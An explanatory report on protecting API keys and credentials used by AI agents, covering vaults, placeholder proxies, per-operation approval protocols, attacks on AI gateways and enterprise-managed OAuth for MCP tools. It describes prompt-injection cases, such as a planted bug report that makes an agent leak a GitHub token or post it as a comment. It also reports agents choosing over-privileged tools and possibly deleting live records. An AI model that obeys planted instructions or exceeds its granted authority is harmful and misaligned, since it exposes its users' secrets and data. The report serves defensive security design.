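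Developers who knew of past incidents were not more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning solo developers about leaks may therefore help less than making a safeguard easy to use.

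*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a direct comparison between working alone and working in an organisation. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about agents' permission requests, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The question was about approving requests, not storing keys, and people may be less careful on personal projects simply because less is at stake. A third (33.6%) also said they had become less careful over time, and someone working alone has no colleague to notice this change.

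Older studies suggest that support matters as well as motivation. *Security in Online Freelance Software Development* (2023) cites research that found very low use of automated security tools among freelancers, even though they are responsible for security. *We are a startup to the core* (2022), an interview study of Turkish software startups, cites a survey in which the obstacle to secure products was a lack of company support rather than developers' reluctance. A solo developer has no company to choose a vault, set it up and explain it, so a missing control may reflect a lack of help as much as a deliberate choice.

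### When the solo judgement is right

For a hobby project, doing without central control is usually reasonable. Suppose Alice's agent works on a private game with a test database, and her key for a model provider draws on a small prepaid balance. If someone steals all 12 of her keys, she loses the balance and spends perhaps two hours replacing the keys, at ten minutes each. A broker that took a weekend to set up would have to prevent many such thefts to be worth the effort.

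The case for giving these controls less weight is much weaker once a developer working alone, such as Alice, holds a client's data or the keys to a live system. The Nx malware would have worked as well on a freelancer's laptop as on a company's. If Alice has a token for a client's private repositories, a thief who takes it can expose the client's code. Even without an attacker, an agent that can open her live database might delete customer records while trying to fix a test, and she has no colleague who might notice in time.

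A developer working alone needs records too. Alice may need to know whether she, her agent or a thief issued a refund in her client's payment system. One of Krause's interviewees was uncomfortable at being unable to say for certain that nobody had misused the leaked secrets. A client whose customer data may have leaked will want to know whether anyone misused the secrets, and Alice cannot tell them without logs.

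A freelancer also leaves an organisation at the end of every contract. The client's keys stay on Alice's laptop until she deletes them, and they keep working until they expire or the client cancels them. She can ask each client at the start for credentials that only she will use, so that the client does not have to replace a shared key when she leaves.

### Cheap measures that carry over

A solo developer can get much of the benefit of central control without running anything new. Narrowing a token's scope when creating it takes a few minutes, and would have stopped the leak in the Invariant Labs demonstration. A narrow scope does not prevent mistakes within it, so an agent allowed to edit one repository can still damage that repository.

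An expiry date cancels a token even if everyone has forgotten it, but it also creates work. Replacing 12 tokens every 90 days means about 49 replacements a year, compared with 12 if each token lasts a year. A developer who finds that excessive could keep the 90-day limit only for the few tokens that reach client data or live systems.

Spending limits are useful on keys for model providers and cloud services, where a thief or an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill. The limit has to block further use, not just send an alert, because the developer may be asleep when the alert arrives. If a service offers no such limit, a prepaid balance without automatic top-up has much the same effect.

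Separate test keys do the most to contain an agent's errors. Many payment systems offer a test mode that moves no real money, and a developer can fill a test database with made-up customers. The agent then uses the test keys by default. This only helps if the agent cannot read the live keys, so keeping both sets in one `.env` file removes the protection. Three of Krause's 14 interviewees kept development and live systems separate.

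Automatic scanning takes a solo developer almost no effort, since GitHub searches public repositories for known kinds of secret by default. GitHub had alerted 7 of the 14 interviewees to their leaks, and in two cases the alert led to automatic revocation. But three interviewees discovered the leak only weeks after the alert arrived. A written list of every key and the page for cancelling it would help a developer act quickly on such an alert.

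### Events that should change the decision

Malik and colleagues at Microsoft recommend command-line tools for a solo developer on personal projects and MCP for teams of five or more who share agents. They estimate that MCP becomes cheaper at about five users, but that figure comes from a cost model, not from measurements of real teams. The security comparison behind it also compares an unrestricted command line with a properly configured MCP server, a choice that largely determines the result.

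Counting copies of a credential puts the threshold earlier, at the second person, but leaves out the work of running a broker. For a team of two to four, giving each person their own key may be a sensible compromise. This adds credentials, but when someone leaves, the team can revoke that person's key without stopping anyone else's agents.

Malik and colleagues recommend MCP for teams above a certain size, but they also recommend it for any access to live data and for regulated industries, however small the team. Their advice for personal projects therefore doesn't cover a solo developer who holds a client's database password.

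| Event | What changes | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| First customer data or live key | A theft or an agent's mistake can harm other people | Move that key out of the agent's reach and log its use |
| First hire or contractor | Someone can leave with a working key | Give each person separate credentials, and compare the cost of a broker |
| First contract with security terms, or first regulated data | Someone may ask for proof of who had access | Keep central logs and review access regularly |
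| First agent that runs unattended or on a second machine | Copies multiply, and nobody is watching | Give the agent its own narrow credentials |
| About five people sharing agents | Departures and changes of role become routine | Adopt central sign-in and a broker, unless the team's own costs argue against it |

The first hire is a particularly good time to move keys off the developer's laptop. A developer working alone can move 12 keys in an afternoon, but a company that waits until it has 40 engineers must find and retire up to 480 copies, 12 for each engineer, while their agents are still using them.

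## Vaults and brokers that keep secrets outside the agent

If the company moves its keys off 40 laptops, it has to decide where to keep them and whether an agent should ever see them. OpenAI and Anthropic can run a customer's agents on their own servers, and both offer a design that hides the keys from the agent. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the company's other systems, and the sandbox contains only a stand-in for each key.

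### How a placeholder stands in for a secret

Suppose Alice's agent reads bug reports by calling GitHub directly from a sandbox. OpenAI's documentation on vaults and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describe nearly the same sequence of steps for such a call.

1. Someone at the company creates a vault and adds Alice's GitHub token under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN`, with a list of the hosts that may receive it. A host is the server name in a web address, such as `api.github.com`.
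2. The vault keeps the token in a write-only field. The company can replace or delete the token later, but no request to the vault returns it.
3. The company's application starts a session and passes the vault's identifier, so the token does not appear in the agent's instructions or settings.
4. The sandbox starts with an environment variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which contains a meaningless placeholder.
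5. The agent runs a command that sends a request to GitHub. The command puts the placeholder in a header, the part of a web request that usually carries credentials.
6. A proxy, through which the sandbox's outgoing traffic passes, checks the destination. If the credential's list includes that host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
7. GitHub checks the token as usual and returns the bug reports to the sandbox.

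If a script in the sandbox prints the variable, the model receives only the placeholder. A saved command or a published settings file would also contain only the placeholder, so this design would prevent many of the accidental leaks that Chen and colleagues and Apiiro found.

The write-only field also stops administrators who manage the vault from copying a key out of it, although whoever created the token may still have a copy. Both companies lock the MCP server's address when someone creates a credential for it, and OpenAI also locks the approved hosts. Otherwise, someone with access to the vault could change the address and have the secret sent to their own server.

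MCP connections need no placeholder because the platform connects to the MCP server from outside the sandbox and adds the token itself. OpenAI's example allows the agent only two of the GitHub server's tools, one for searching issues and one for reading them. The token is never in the sandbox, so the agent cannot bypass this list as it could on Alice's laptop. With a placeholder, the agent can send GitHub any request that the token permits. If a suitable MCP server exists, using it usually gives the agent less access, whether the company selects tools for each session or approves them for everyone.

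### Where the agent may connect and where the secret may go

OpenAI's design uses two lists of hosts. The `allowed_domains` list names the hosts the sandbox may connect to. Each credential also has its own `allowed_hosts` list, which names the hosts the proxy may send that secret to. Suppose Alice's agent also downloads software packages from the npm registry.

| Destination | In the sandbox's list | In the token's list | Result |
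|---|---|---|---|
| `api.github.com` | Yes | Yes | GitHub receives the real token |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Yes | No | The connection works, but the proxy does not supply the token |
| An attacker's server | No | No | The sandbox cannot connect |

With a single list, the company would have to either block the package registry or let it receive the GitHub token. The sandbox's list also protects information other than credentials. If the company allowed all connections, a planted instruction could make the agent send private source code to an attacker's server, though not the token.

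OpenAI accepts only exact host names in a credential's list of allowed hosts, without paths or wildcards. The list can therefore limit a token to GitHub, but only the token's own scope can limit it to one repository.

Anthropic also lets a company leave a credential unrestricted, so that it works with any host, for agents that contact hosts nobody can name in advance, but strongly recommends against it. If a credential is unrestricted, an attacker could plant text that causes the agent to send its placeholder to the attacker's server. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token on the way out, unless the sandbox's network rules blocked the connection.

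A similar leak could happen through an approved host. Anthropic's proxy can insert a secret into a request's headers, its body or both, and it does both by default. The body holds the request's content, such as the text of a comment. Suppose a bug report contains an instruction to post the value of `GITHUB_TOKEN` as a public comment. The agent has only the placeholder, but GitHub is an approved host, so a proxy that also searches the body would put the real token in the comment. Limiting substitution to headers prevents this, and most services accept a key there. Anthropic describes the body as the more exposed location because agents often assemble it from the content they are working on.

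### What a placeholder cannot do

A placeholder works only when a program sends the secret unchanged. Some services instead require the program to use the secret in a calculation. With AWS, for example, the program combines its secret key with the details of a request to produce a signature, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. If the program signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong. The proxy can't fix it by replacing the placeholder with the real key, because the placeholder does not appear in the request.

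OpenAI suggests keeping such keys in the company's own application, which can offer the agent a function that carries out the whole operation. Another option is a proxy that signs requests itself. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes one that gives agents fake AWS keys. The proxy checks each request that an agent signs with a fake key, re-signs it with the real one, and logs which AWS action the request would perform. Such a proxy has to implement AWS's signing method, so a company would need different software for a service that uses another method.

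Some programs that don't sign requests still check at startup that a key has the right format, and may reject a placeholder. Others exchange a stored secret for a temporary token. The proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the token arrives in the sandbox unprotected, and the agent can read or print it. The Google Workspace skill that printed its access and refresh tokens could still leak them this way if it obtained them during the session. Anthropic advises companies to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

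OpenAI does not supply placeholder credentials to agents that companies run on their own machines. Anthropic says that these companies can get the same behaviour by running their own proxy. The proxy would usually have to decrypt the agent's web traffic to read and replace the header that holds the placeholder. It could then see everything the agent sends through it, including customer data, so the company would have to protect the proxy accordingly. An agent that bypassed the proxy would have only a useless placeholder, but it could still send out any files it had read.

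### Who can read the secret in other designs

**A remote tool server** holds the key and carries out operations for the agent. For example, the company's shared MCP server for payments could offer a tool called `refund_order` and add the payment key after the agent calls it. Neither Alice nor her agent sees the key, but the server's administrators can read it, and so could an intruder who took over the server. The server can sign requests because it has the real secret. It can also enforce rules that the payment system doesn't offer, such as a $50 limit on each refund. But someone has to write and maintain every operation.

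A token vault stores the long-lived refresh token and gives the company's application a new access token on request. The application can read that access token, and so can the agent if it runs in the same process. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a server issues tokens this way, the requester still ends up with a usable token. A thief who copies a one-hour token can use it for at most an hour, but a thief who controls the application can keep requesting new ones.

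Many companies already have a secrets manager, such as HashiCorp's Vault, which releases secrets to approved programs and records each request. Using one improves on a `.env` file, because a laptop no longer stores a permanent copy of the key and the company can replace it in one place. But if the agent's own code fetches the key, the agent can print it, save it or send it elsewhere.

| Design | Can the agent read the secret? | Who else can, besides the outside service? |
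|---|---|---|
| Placeholder and proxy | No, unless a service sends it back | Whoever runs the vault and proxy |
| Remote tool server | No | Whoever runs the tool server |
| Token vault | Often a short-lived token, but not the refresh token | The application, and whoever runs the vault |
| Secrets manager | Yes, once its code fetches it | Other permitted programs, and usually the manager's administrators |

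Yu and colleagues rated several existing systems on whether a compromised agent would expose secrets. They judged that HashiCorp's pattern for AI agents would, and that two smaller systems, Aegis and IronClaw, would not. A proxy for Anthropic's agent development kit got a partial rating because its protection depended on how a company set it up. The researchers, who were proposing a rival design, based their ratings on public documentation and did not test the systems.

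Someone who cannot read a secret may still be able to use it. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace, a shared area within a customer's account, could refer to any vault in it when starting a session. The November version omits this warning but describes no new restriction, so a company should assume that key holders still have this access.

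Suppose all 40 engineers have a key to the same workspace. Any of them could start a session with Alice's vault and post messages under her name without seeing her chat token. Giving each engineer a separate vault would not prevent this. If an engineer copied the workspace key into a `.env` file, anyone who found it could use every credential in the workspace. The company could instead keep the key in one application that checks who is making a request before it starts a session.

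### How an agent can misuse a secret it cannot see

A placeholder would not have stopped the leak that a planted bug report caused in the Invariant Labs demonstration. The proxy would have added the token to every request, because they all went to GitHub, an approved host.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate access for them. A broker helps mainly by limiting what the attacker can steal. Without the token, the attacker has to work through the agent, and the broker can record the requests. A single permitted request may still be enough to delete a database or publish a customer list.

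Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can restrict an agent. It can limit which tools the agent sees, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, restrict the arguments the agent may give a tool, cap how much data comes back, and limit how much authority the agent passes to other agents. Hiding the key from the agent imposes none of these restrictions. In Anthropic's design, for example, the vault's credentials are available to all the agents in a session, although an agent can use an MCP credential only if its own definition includes the server that credential is for.

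*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three common tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default they do not check whether the agent is authorised to make a particular call with particular arguments. A developer who provides a refund tool for a $40 refund may therefore have permitted a $4,000 refund too.

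Even when nobody is attacking them, agents can use more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, even though a less powerful tool would have done the job. A company cannot rely on the agent to pick the safer tool, so it is better to remove the powerful one when a task does not require it.

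### Approving one operation at a time

The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), designed by Yu and colleagues, requires the user to approve a specific operation that the agent proposes, such as refunding $40 to a customer. A separate program called the custodian, which can run on the user's machine or on a server, holds the secrets in encrypted form and never gives them to the agent.

1. The agent proposes the operation in a fixed format. This states the kind of action, the credential to use, any limits such as the amount, an expiry time, and how many times the custodian may carry it out.
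2. The custodian generates a random value, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes. It sends *r* and the proposal to Alice's phone.
3. The phone shows Alice the whole operation. If she approves, a passkey on the phone signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). Here *o* is the operation, ‖ joins pieces of data, the label is a fixed text that marks the signature's purpose, and H produces a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes. The passkey also helps to produce a key that unlocks the custodian's store.
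4. The custodian checks that *r* is unused and has not expired. It calculates β again from the operation it has received and checks Alice's signature against the result.
5. If the signature matches, the custodian decrypts the payment key, issues the refund and returns the result to the agent.

If a compromised agent changed $40 to $4,000 after Alice's approval, H(*o*) would change and the custodian would reject the signature. If the agent asked for $4,000 from the start, Alice would have to notice the amount on her screen and refuse the request.

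Yu and colleagues list seven security properties and prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that SUDP has six of them. These include keeping the secret from a compromised agent and limiting each approval to the operation that the user saw. Protecting secrets in the custodian's memory while it uses them requires special hardware. The proof depends on the phone displaying the operation completely, and on nothing relevant changing between approval and execution. If Alice approved "refund order 1182" without an amount, someone who could edit the order could still change the refund after she approved it.

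SUDP adds less than a millisecond to each call in the researchers' own implementation, not counting the time a person takes to decide. At ten seconds each, approving 100 calls a day would take Alice about 17 minutes. SUDP therefore lets her approve several operations with one signature, or grant a standing approval with no limit on the number of uses. Yu and colleagues intend standing approvals for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could read anything the approval covered, so a standing approval offers much the same protection as a narrow scope.

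### Calculating the permissions for a task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks for approval less often by grouping actions. The system sits between the agent and outside services and holds the user's credentials without giving them to the agent. It starts with no permissions. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it expects to make, and MiniScope calculates the least sensitive set of permissions that covers them all. It takes the permissions from each service's OAuth scopes and treats a scope that allows more tools as more sensitive.

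If the plan needs a permission that the user has not granted, MiniScope asks the user for it, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. It then checks every call and forwards only those that the granted permissions allow. Ordinary code does the checking, so planted text cannot make it allow a call that the permissions forbid.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The system increased running time by 1–6%, though the paper also gives a figure of up to 7%. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Newer models might do better, but a calculation gives the same answer every time and does not depend on how a model interprets a request.

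The burden on users is less certain. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of interactions, depending on their habits. At 50 requests a day, that would be 9 to 30 prompts. The simulation cannot show whether real people would become less careful with these prompts over time, as some practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey did.

MiniScope does not stop an agent from misusing a permission it already has. If Alice lets her agent read email to find one invoice, a planted instruction can make it read the rest of her mailbox. Zhu and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for fewer permission prompts.

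There may be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says the MiniScope paper does not discuss this. Suppose one scope allows an agent to read every repository and another allows it to read and write in a single repository. Either would let it read a bug report in that repository, but neither scope includes the other. A program can choose between them only by giving each a risk score, so somebody has to decide whether reading every repository is worse than changing one.

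*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which also restricts the arguments of each call, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. PAuth derives the permitted calls from the task as the user wrote it. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, and on a deployment of the agent OpenClaw.

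A perfect score on these tests does not show how PAuth would handle vague requests. Surapani and colleagues note that a task can be ambiguous when a system divides it into permitted steps, and that a manipulated prompt may lead the system to request more than the user intended. If Alice asks her agent to "sort out yesterday's refunds", no system can derive the right amounts from that sentence alone. Surapani and colleagues also want researchers to report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. The published figures for SUDP, MiniScope and PAuth measure different things, so they do not show which would suit a company best.

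### Attacks on brokers

A broker that holds everyone's keys is worth more to an attacker than any one laptop. The clearest evidence concerns software that holds keys for AI models, such as LiteLLM and Dify. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that stores keys for several model providers and lets a company's programs reach those providers through one address. Dify is a tool for building AI applications that stores such keys in its settings.

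CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that the company's decoy servers had captured requests from attackers' AI agents between October 3 and November 5. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for testing whether attackers can break into a system. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals had used ARTEX since at least August and sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

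Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to steal API keys. The agents searched the public internet for LiteLLM, Dify and similar tools, extracted the stored keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The attackers then used stolen model access to run the search for more keys. Amazon had set up decoys that posed as language model services. The attackers' agents used these decoys as their models, and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool histories and findings, which described work against hundreds of targets.

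Most of the methods were simple. The agents tried installations that nobody had finished setting up, management pages without a login, and default passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key. They also used known software flaws. A company could have blocked many of these attempts by changing the defaults and keeping the gateway off the public internet.

Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from decoys, not from investigations at victims. The decoys show in unusual detail what the attackers were looking for, but not how many targets lost keys.

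Attackers have broken into such systems in other incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an intrusion into a server named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use AI models on AWS. The intruder used the server to mine cryptocurrency. The security firm Sekoia set up a decoy of Flowise, another tool for building agents, and watched an attacker steal its credentials and then try to misuse its agent. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, link nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to the growth of attacks run by agents.

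The most serious case involved LiteLLM's own developers. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that in May the developers accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. They removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to enter the tool and take a GitHub token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories.

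The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. It was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. One key to a system that held other keys put thousands of unrelated organisations at risk. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malicious version also installed a backdoor, so replacing stolen keys would not have secured an affected machine.

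### When concentration is worth the risk

Whether a broker reduces the risk of theft depends on how the company stored its keys before. Suppose each of the 40 laptops holds 12 keys of its own and has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. On average, thieves take 40 × 0.02 × 12 = 9.6 keys a year. If the company moves all 480 keys to a broker with a yearly chance *q* of a break-in, the average becomes 480*q*, which is lower only if *q* is below the 2% chance for a single laptop.

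If the engineers instead share 12 keys, a break-in at any laptop exposes all of them. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A broker holding the same 12 keys is safer as long as its own chance of a break-in that year is below 55%.

These probabilities are invented, and real break-ins are not independent, since a malicious package such as Nx can reach many laptops at once. The averages also don't show how bad the worst case is. Losing 12 of Alice's keys might take an afternoon to fix, but losing all 480 would stop most of the company's agents while staff replaced every key. But one server is easier to protect and watch than 40 laptops. A company that cannot keep a broker updated and off the public internet may do better to pay a provider to run one, although it must then trust the provider with its keys.

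Isolation makes a break-in less likely. Application Security Standards recommends putting management pages behind a private network and, if a gateway must be public, exposing only the part that handles requests to models. It also recommends requiring a login on every part that remains reachable and testing that the login works.

Separate vaults limit what one break-in exposes. The company could keep the payment system's keys apart from those for chat and bug reports, and give each vault its own administrators and unlocking key. Dividing the keys among 40 vaults achieves little if one workspace key opens them all. SUDP goes further by encrypting the custodian's store with a key that cannot be produced without the user's passkey, so an intruder who copies the stored files cannot read them. A standing approval weakens this protection, because the custodian apparently has to keep the unlocking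 key for as long as the approval lasts.

Narrow scopes and spending limits matter more as attacks get faster. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes experiments in which AI agents went from a leaked AWS key to downloading data from cloud storage in about a minute, too quickly for most companies to notice and cancel the key. Digital Matters recommends giving each application its own key to the gateway, with its own budget, so that anyone who steals a key can spend only that application's budget.

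None of these measures keeps the agents working if the broker fails. A broker that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Bug summaries can wait until the broker recovers. For urgent work, such as stopping a faulty payment job, the company could keep a few emergency credentials in a separate store that only two administrators can open, with an alert whenever anyone does.

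## Central sign-on for agent tools

A vault can store a token for every engineer and every service, but someone has to obtain those tokens first. The standard method for remote MCP servers is OAuth, which requires each user to approve each connection.

### What separate approvals cost

The first time Alice's agent contacts the chat service's MCP server, the server rejects the request and directs the agent application to the authorization server, which issues access tokens for the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol lets a service run its own authorization server or use another provider's. The application opens the authorization server's page in Alice's browser. She signs in to the chat service, reads and approves the list of scopes, and the application receives an access token.

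With 12 services, the 40 engineers have to approve 480 connections, and a thirteenth service adds 40 more. An engineer who uses two agent applications has to approve each service twice, once in each application. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an engineer at Ramp, a finance software company with 2,000 employees, recalls that every new hire faced "a queue of per-connector OAuth approvals".

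The approvals are also hard to oversee. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) points out that OAuth connects the two applications directly, so the connection isn't visible to the identity provider Alice uses to sign in to both. The Model Context Protocol project also warns that users can connect a personal account to a work tool. When Alice leaves, the company can close her work account, but tokens the services have already issued may still work, so someone has to check all 12 services for her connections.

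Letting only administrators approve connections can make matters worse. Supabase, which hosts databases, used to allow only an organisation's owners to connect Claude to it. Its security chief says the alternative was to give everyone on the team a personal access token.

### One approval by the company

Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) is an optional MCP extension that moves the approval from each user to the company's identity provider. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the extension, which became stable in June 2026. Parecki works for Okta, which sells an identity provider and promotes the same method under the name Cross App Access.

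The method depends on a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a short set of named fields with a digital signature. Anyone who holds one can normally read it, but changing a field makes the signature invalid.

The agent application and the chat service must both already use the company's identity provider for staff sign-in. An administrator then allows the application to reach the chat service and chooses which groups may use it and with which scopes. After that, a request works as follows.

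1. Alice signs in to her agent application through the identity provider. The application receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. Her agent needs the chat service. The application sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an assertion for that service, listing the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this application. It then applies the company's policy, which can depend on Alice's groups, her role and conditions such as the device she is using.
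4. If the policy allows the request, the identity provider returns a signed ID-JAG. Otherwise the application receives an error and never gets a token for the service.
5. The application sends the assertion to the chat service's authorization server, along with proof of its own identity.
6. The authorization server checks the assertion, finds Alice's account and issues its own access token.
7. The agent calls the chat service's MCP server with this token until it expires.

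Alice takes part only in the first step, and the application can repeat the later steps for each service without asking her. The chat service still controls what its own tokens permit. Atlassian, which has built this for its own MCP server, treats the assertion as permission to consider a request, which it may still refuse or grant with narrower scopes.

### What the assertion contains

An assertion for Alice's agent might contain these fields. The values are invented.

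| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The identity provider that signed it | `https://login.company.example` |
| `sub` | The identity provider's identifier for the user | `u-1042` (Alice) |
| `aud` | The only authorization server that may accept it | `https://auth.chat.example` |
| `client_id` | The agent application, under the identifier that the chat service uses for it | `agent-app-7` |
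| `resource` | The MCP server that the application wants to reach | `https://mcp.chat.example` |
| `scope` | The permissions that the company's policy allows | `chat.read chat.write` |
| `iat` and `exp` | The times of issue and expiry | 10:00 and 10:05 |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this assertion | `a81f20` |

All fields are mandatory except `resource` and `scope`. Parecki and colleagues set no maximum lifetime, and their examples range from one minute to about 17 minutes.

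The chat service must check who issued an assertion as well as whether its signature is valid, because anyone can set up an identity provider and sign a statement about Alice. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* therefore tells services to keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer and to reject assertions from any other issuer.

The service must also check that `aud` names its own authorization server and no other. Otherwise a dishonest project-management service could take the assertion it received from Alice's application and try to use it at the chat service. The `client_id` must match the application presenting the assertion, so a different application that steals a copy cannot redeem it. A label in the header identifies the type of token, which prevents the service from accepting an ordinary ID token by mistake. An application can also ask the identity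 provider to tie the assertion to a cryptographic key, so that a thief would need the key as well.

The service then has to work out which of its accounts belongs to `u-1042`. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* recommends matching on `sub`, and using the email address only to find accounts that existed before the company adopted EMA. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) warns that an email address may match an account already linked to a different `sub`, and that mistakes can let one person into another's account. If the company later hired a second Alice and gave her the first Alice's old address, a chat service that matched on email alone would open the first Alice's private messages to the new Alice's agent. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, offers to handle most of these checks but says that each service must still decide how to link its own accounts.

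When an access token expires, Alice does not have to sign in again. The application can resubmit the same assertion if it is still valid, or request a new one from the identity provider. Parecki and colleagues advise services not to issue refresh tokens here, so renewals go through the identity provider, where the company's current policy applies. The lifetimes of the assertion and the access token therefore affect how soon a change in Alice's groups reaches the chat service.

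### Why a token should work at only one service

If one access token worked for both the chat service and the payment system, an intruder who took over the chat service could collect the tokens that agents sent it and use them to issue refunds. The Model Context Protocol guards against this by requiring the application to name the server it wants to reach when it requests a token. An authorization server that supports this feature issues a token that works only for the named server.

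MCP preserves this limit by forbidding token forwarding, because a second service could accept Alice's token only if it skipped checking that the token was meant for it. Parecki and colleagues set a similar limit on assertions. They forbid using the same ID-JAG at two authorization servers and suggest using a separate one for each further step in a chain.

EMA has a gap here because the `resource` field is optional. Anthropic notes that some identity providers cannot pass it on, and asks services to accept requests without it. WorkOS points out that the authorization server then has no named MCP server to restrict the token to. If the chat company ran separate MCP servers for messages and administration behind one authorization server, a token with no named server might give access to both. A service can close the gap by choosing a safe default or rejecting requests without the field, though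 rejecting them would shut out some customers.

### Naming the agent as well as the person

South argues that agents should stop impersonating users and act under delegated authority, with a token that identifies both user and agent. OAuth already supports this. When the application exchanges one token for another at the identity provider (step 2), it can submit a subject token for the person and an actor token for the agent. The new token can then name them separately, for example as `"sub": "alice", "act": {"sub": "bug-summary-agent"}`.

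A service that reads both fields can treat the agent differently from the person. It could let Alice delete a channel but refuse when the agent asks on her behalf, and it could log both names.

EMA allows for this but does not yet provide it. The ID-JAG draft permits an actor token in the request and an `act` field in the assertion, but leaves the rules for both to later work. Parecki and colleagues explain that the main danger is an application combining Alice's valid ID token with the token of an unrelated or less trusted agent, and so obtaining an assertion that overstates what the agent may do. An identity provider would need a way to establish that Alice, or the company, had appointed that agent.

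Until such rules exist, the chat service can trace a request to Alice and a particular application, but the `client_id` does not identify an individual agent. If Alice runs three agents in the same application, the chat service receives the same user identifier and `client_id` for all of them.

Agents that serve several people are even harder to manage. Suppose a team channel has an agent that runs on Alice's authority. A colleague who cannot open the salary folder could ask the agent to summarise it, and the file service would treat the request as Alice's and allow it. South found no widely used protocol for agents that act for a group whose members have different permissions.

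### How scopes are set

Under ordinary OAuth, Alice can grant any scope the chat service allows. Under EMA, the identity provider and the service can each remove scopes from the application's request. For example, an application might ask for `chat.read`, `chat.write` and `chat.delete`. If the company's policy for engineers leaves out `chat.delete` and the chat service refuses `chat.write` to outside applications, the access token permits only `chat.read`. WorkOS cites an example from the extension's specification in which engineers using a code editor get read-only access to source code, while the marketing team can read and edit internal documents.

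Users also cannot grant an application more access than the company's policy allows. When an MCP application asks for more scopes, the identity provider can refuse the request under EMA, whereas with a consent screen only Alice's judgement limits what the application gets.

WorkOS acknowledges a drawback, even though it sells software for the new method. Users no longer see the consent screen, where they could notice an excessive request and decline it. Many people click through these screens, so the protection was probably weak, especially for a new hire who saw 12 of them in a morning. But an administrator's mistake now affects more agents than a single user's mistake did. If Alice approves `chat.delete` by accident, only her agent gains it, but if an administrator adds it to the engineers' policy, 40 agents may gain it without anyone seeing a prompt. Trying a new policy on two or three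 people first would catch some of these mistakes.

The identity provider cannot control access more finely than a service's permissions allow. If the chat service has a single scope for reading every channel, the identity provider can only let an agent read all of them or none. The draft also supports structured permissions, which could limit an agent to certain actions in certain places, but each service has to define and enforce its own.

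### Which products support it

EMA works only if the identity provider, the agent application and the service all support it. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to collect reports of combinations that fail.

| | Generally available or supported at launch | Beta, preview or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Identity providers | Okta | Auth0 (beta), Keycloak (experimental) |
| Agent applications | Claude, including Claude Code and Cowork | VS Code (preview) |
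| Services | Asana, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack, Supabase | Atlassian (private beta), Exa, Miro, Zoom |

WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the feature generally available on August 24, 2026, for organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. At that point, it supported only one identity provider, Okta. WorkOS lists Atlassian among the supported services, but Atlassian's undated account describes a private beta. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, had added a preview in June.

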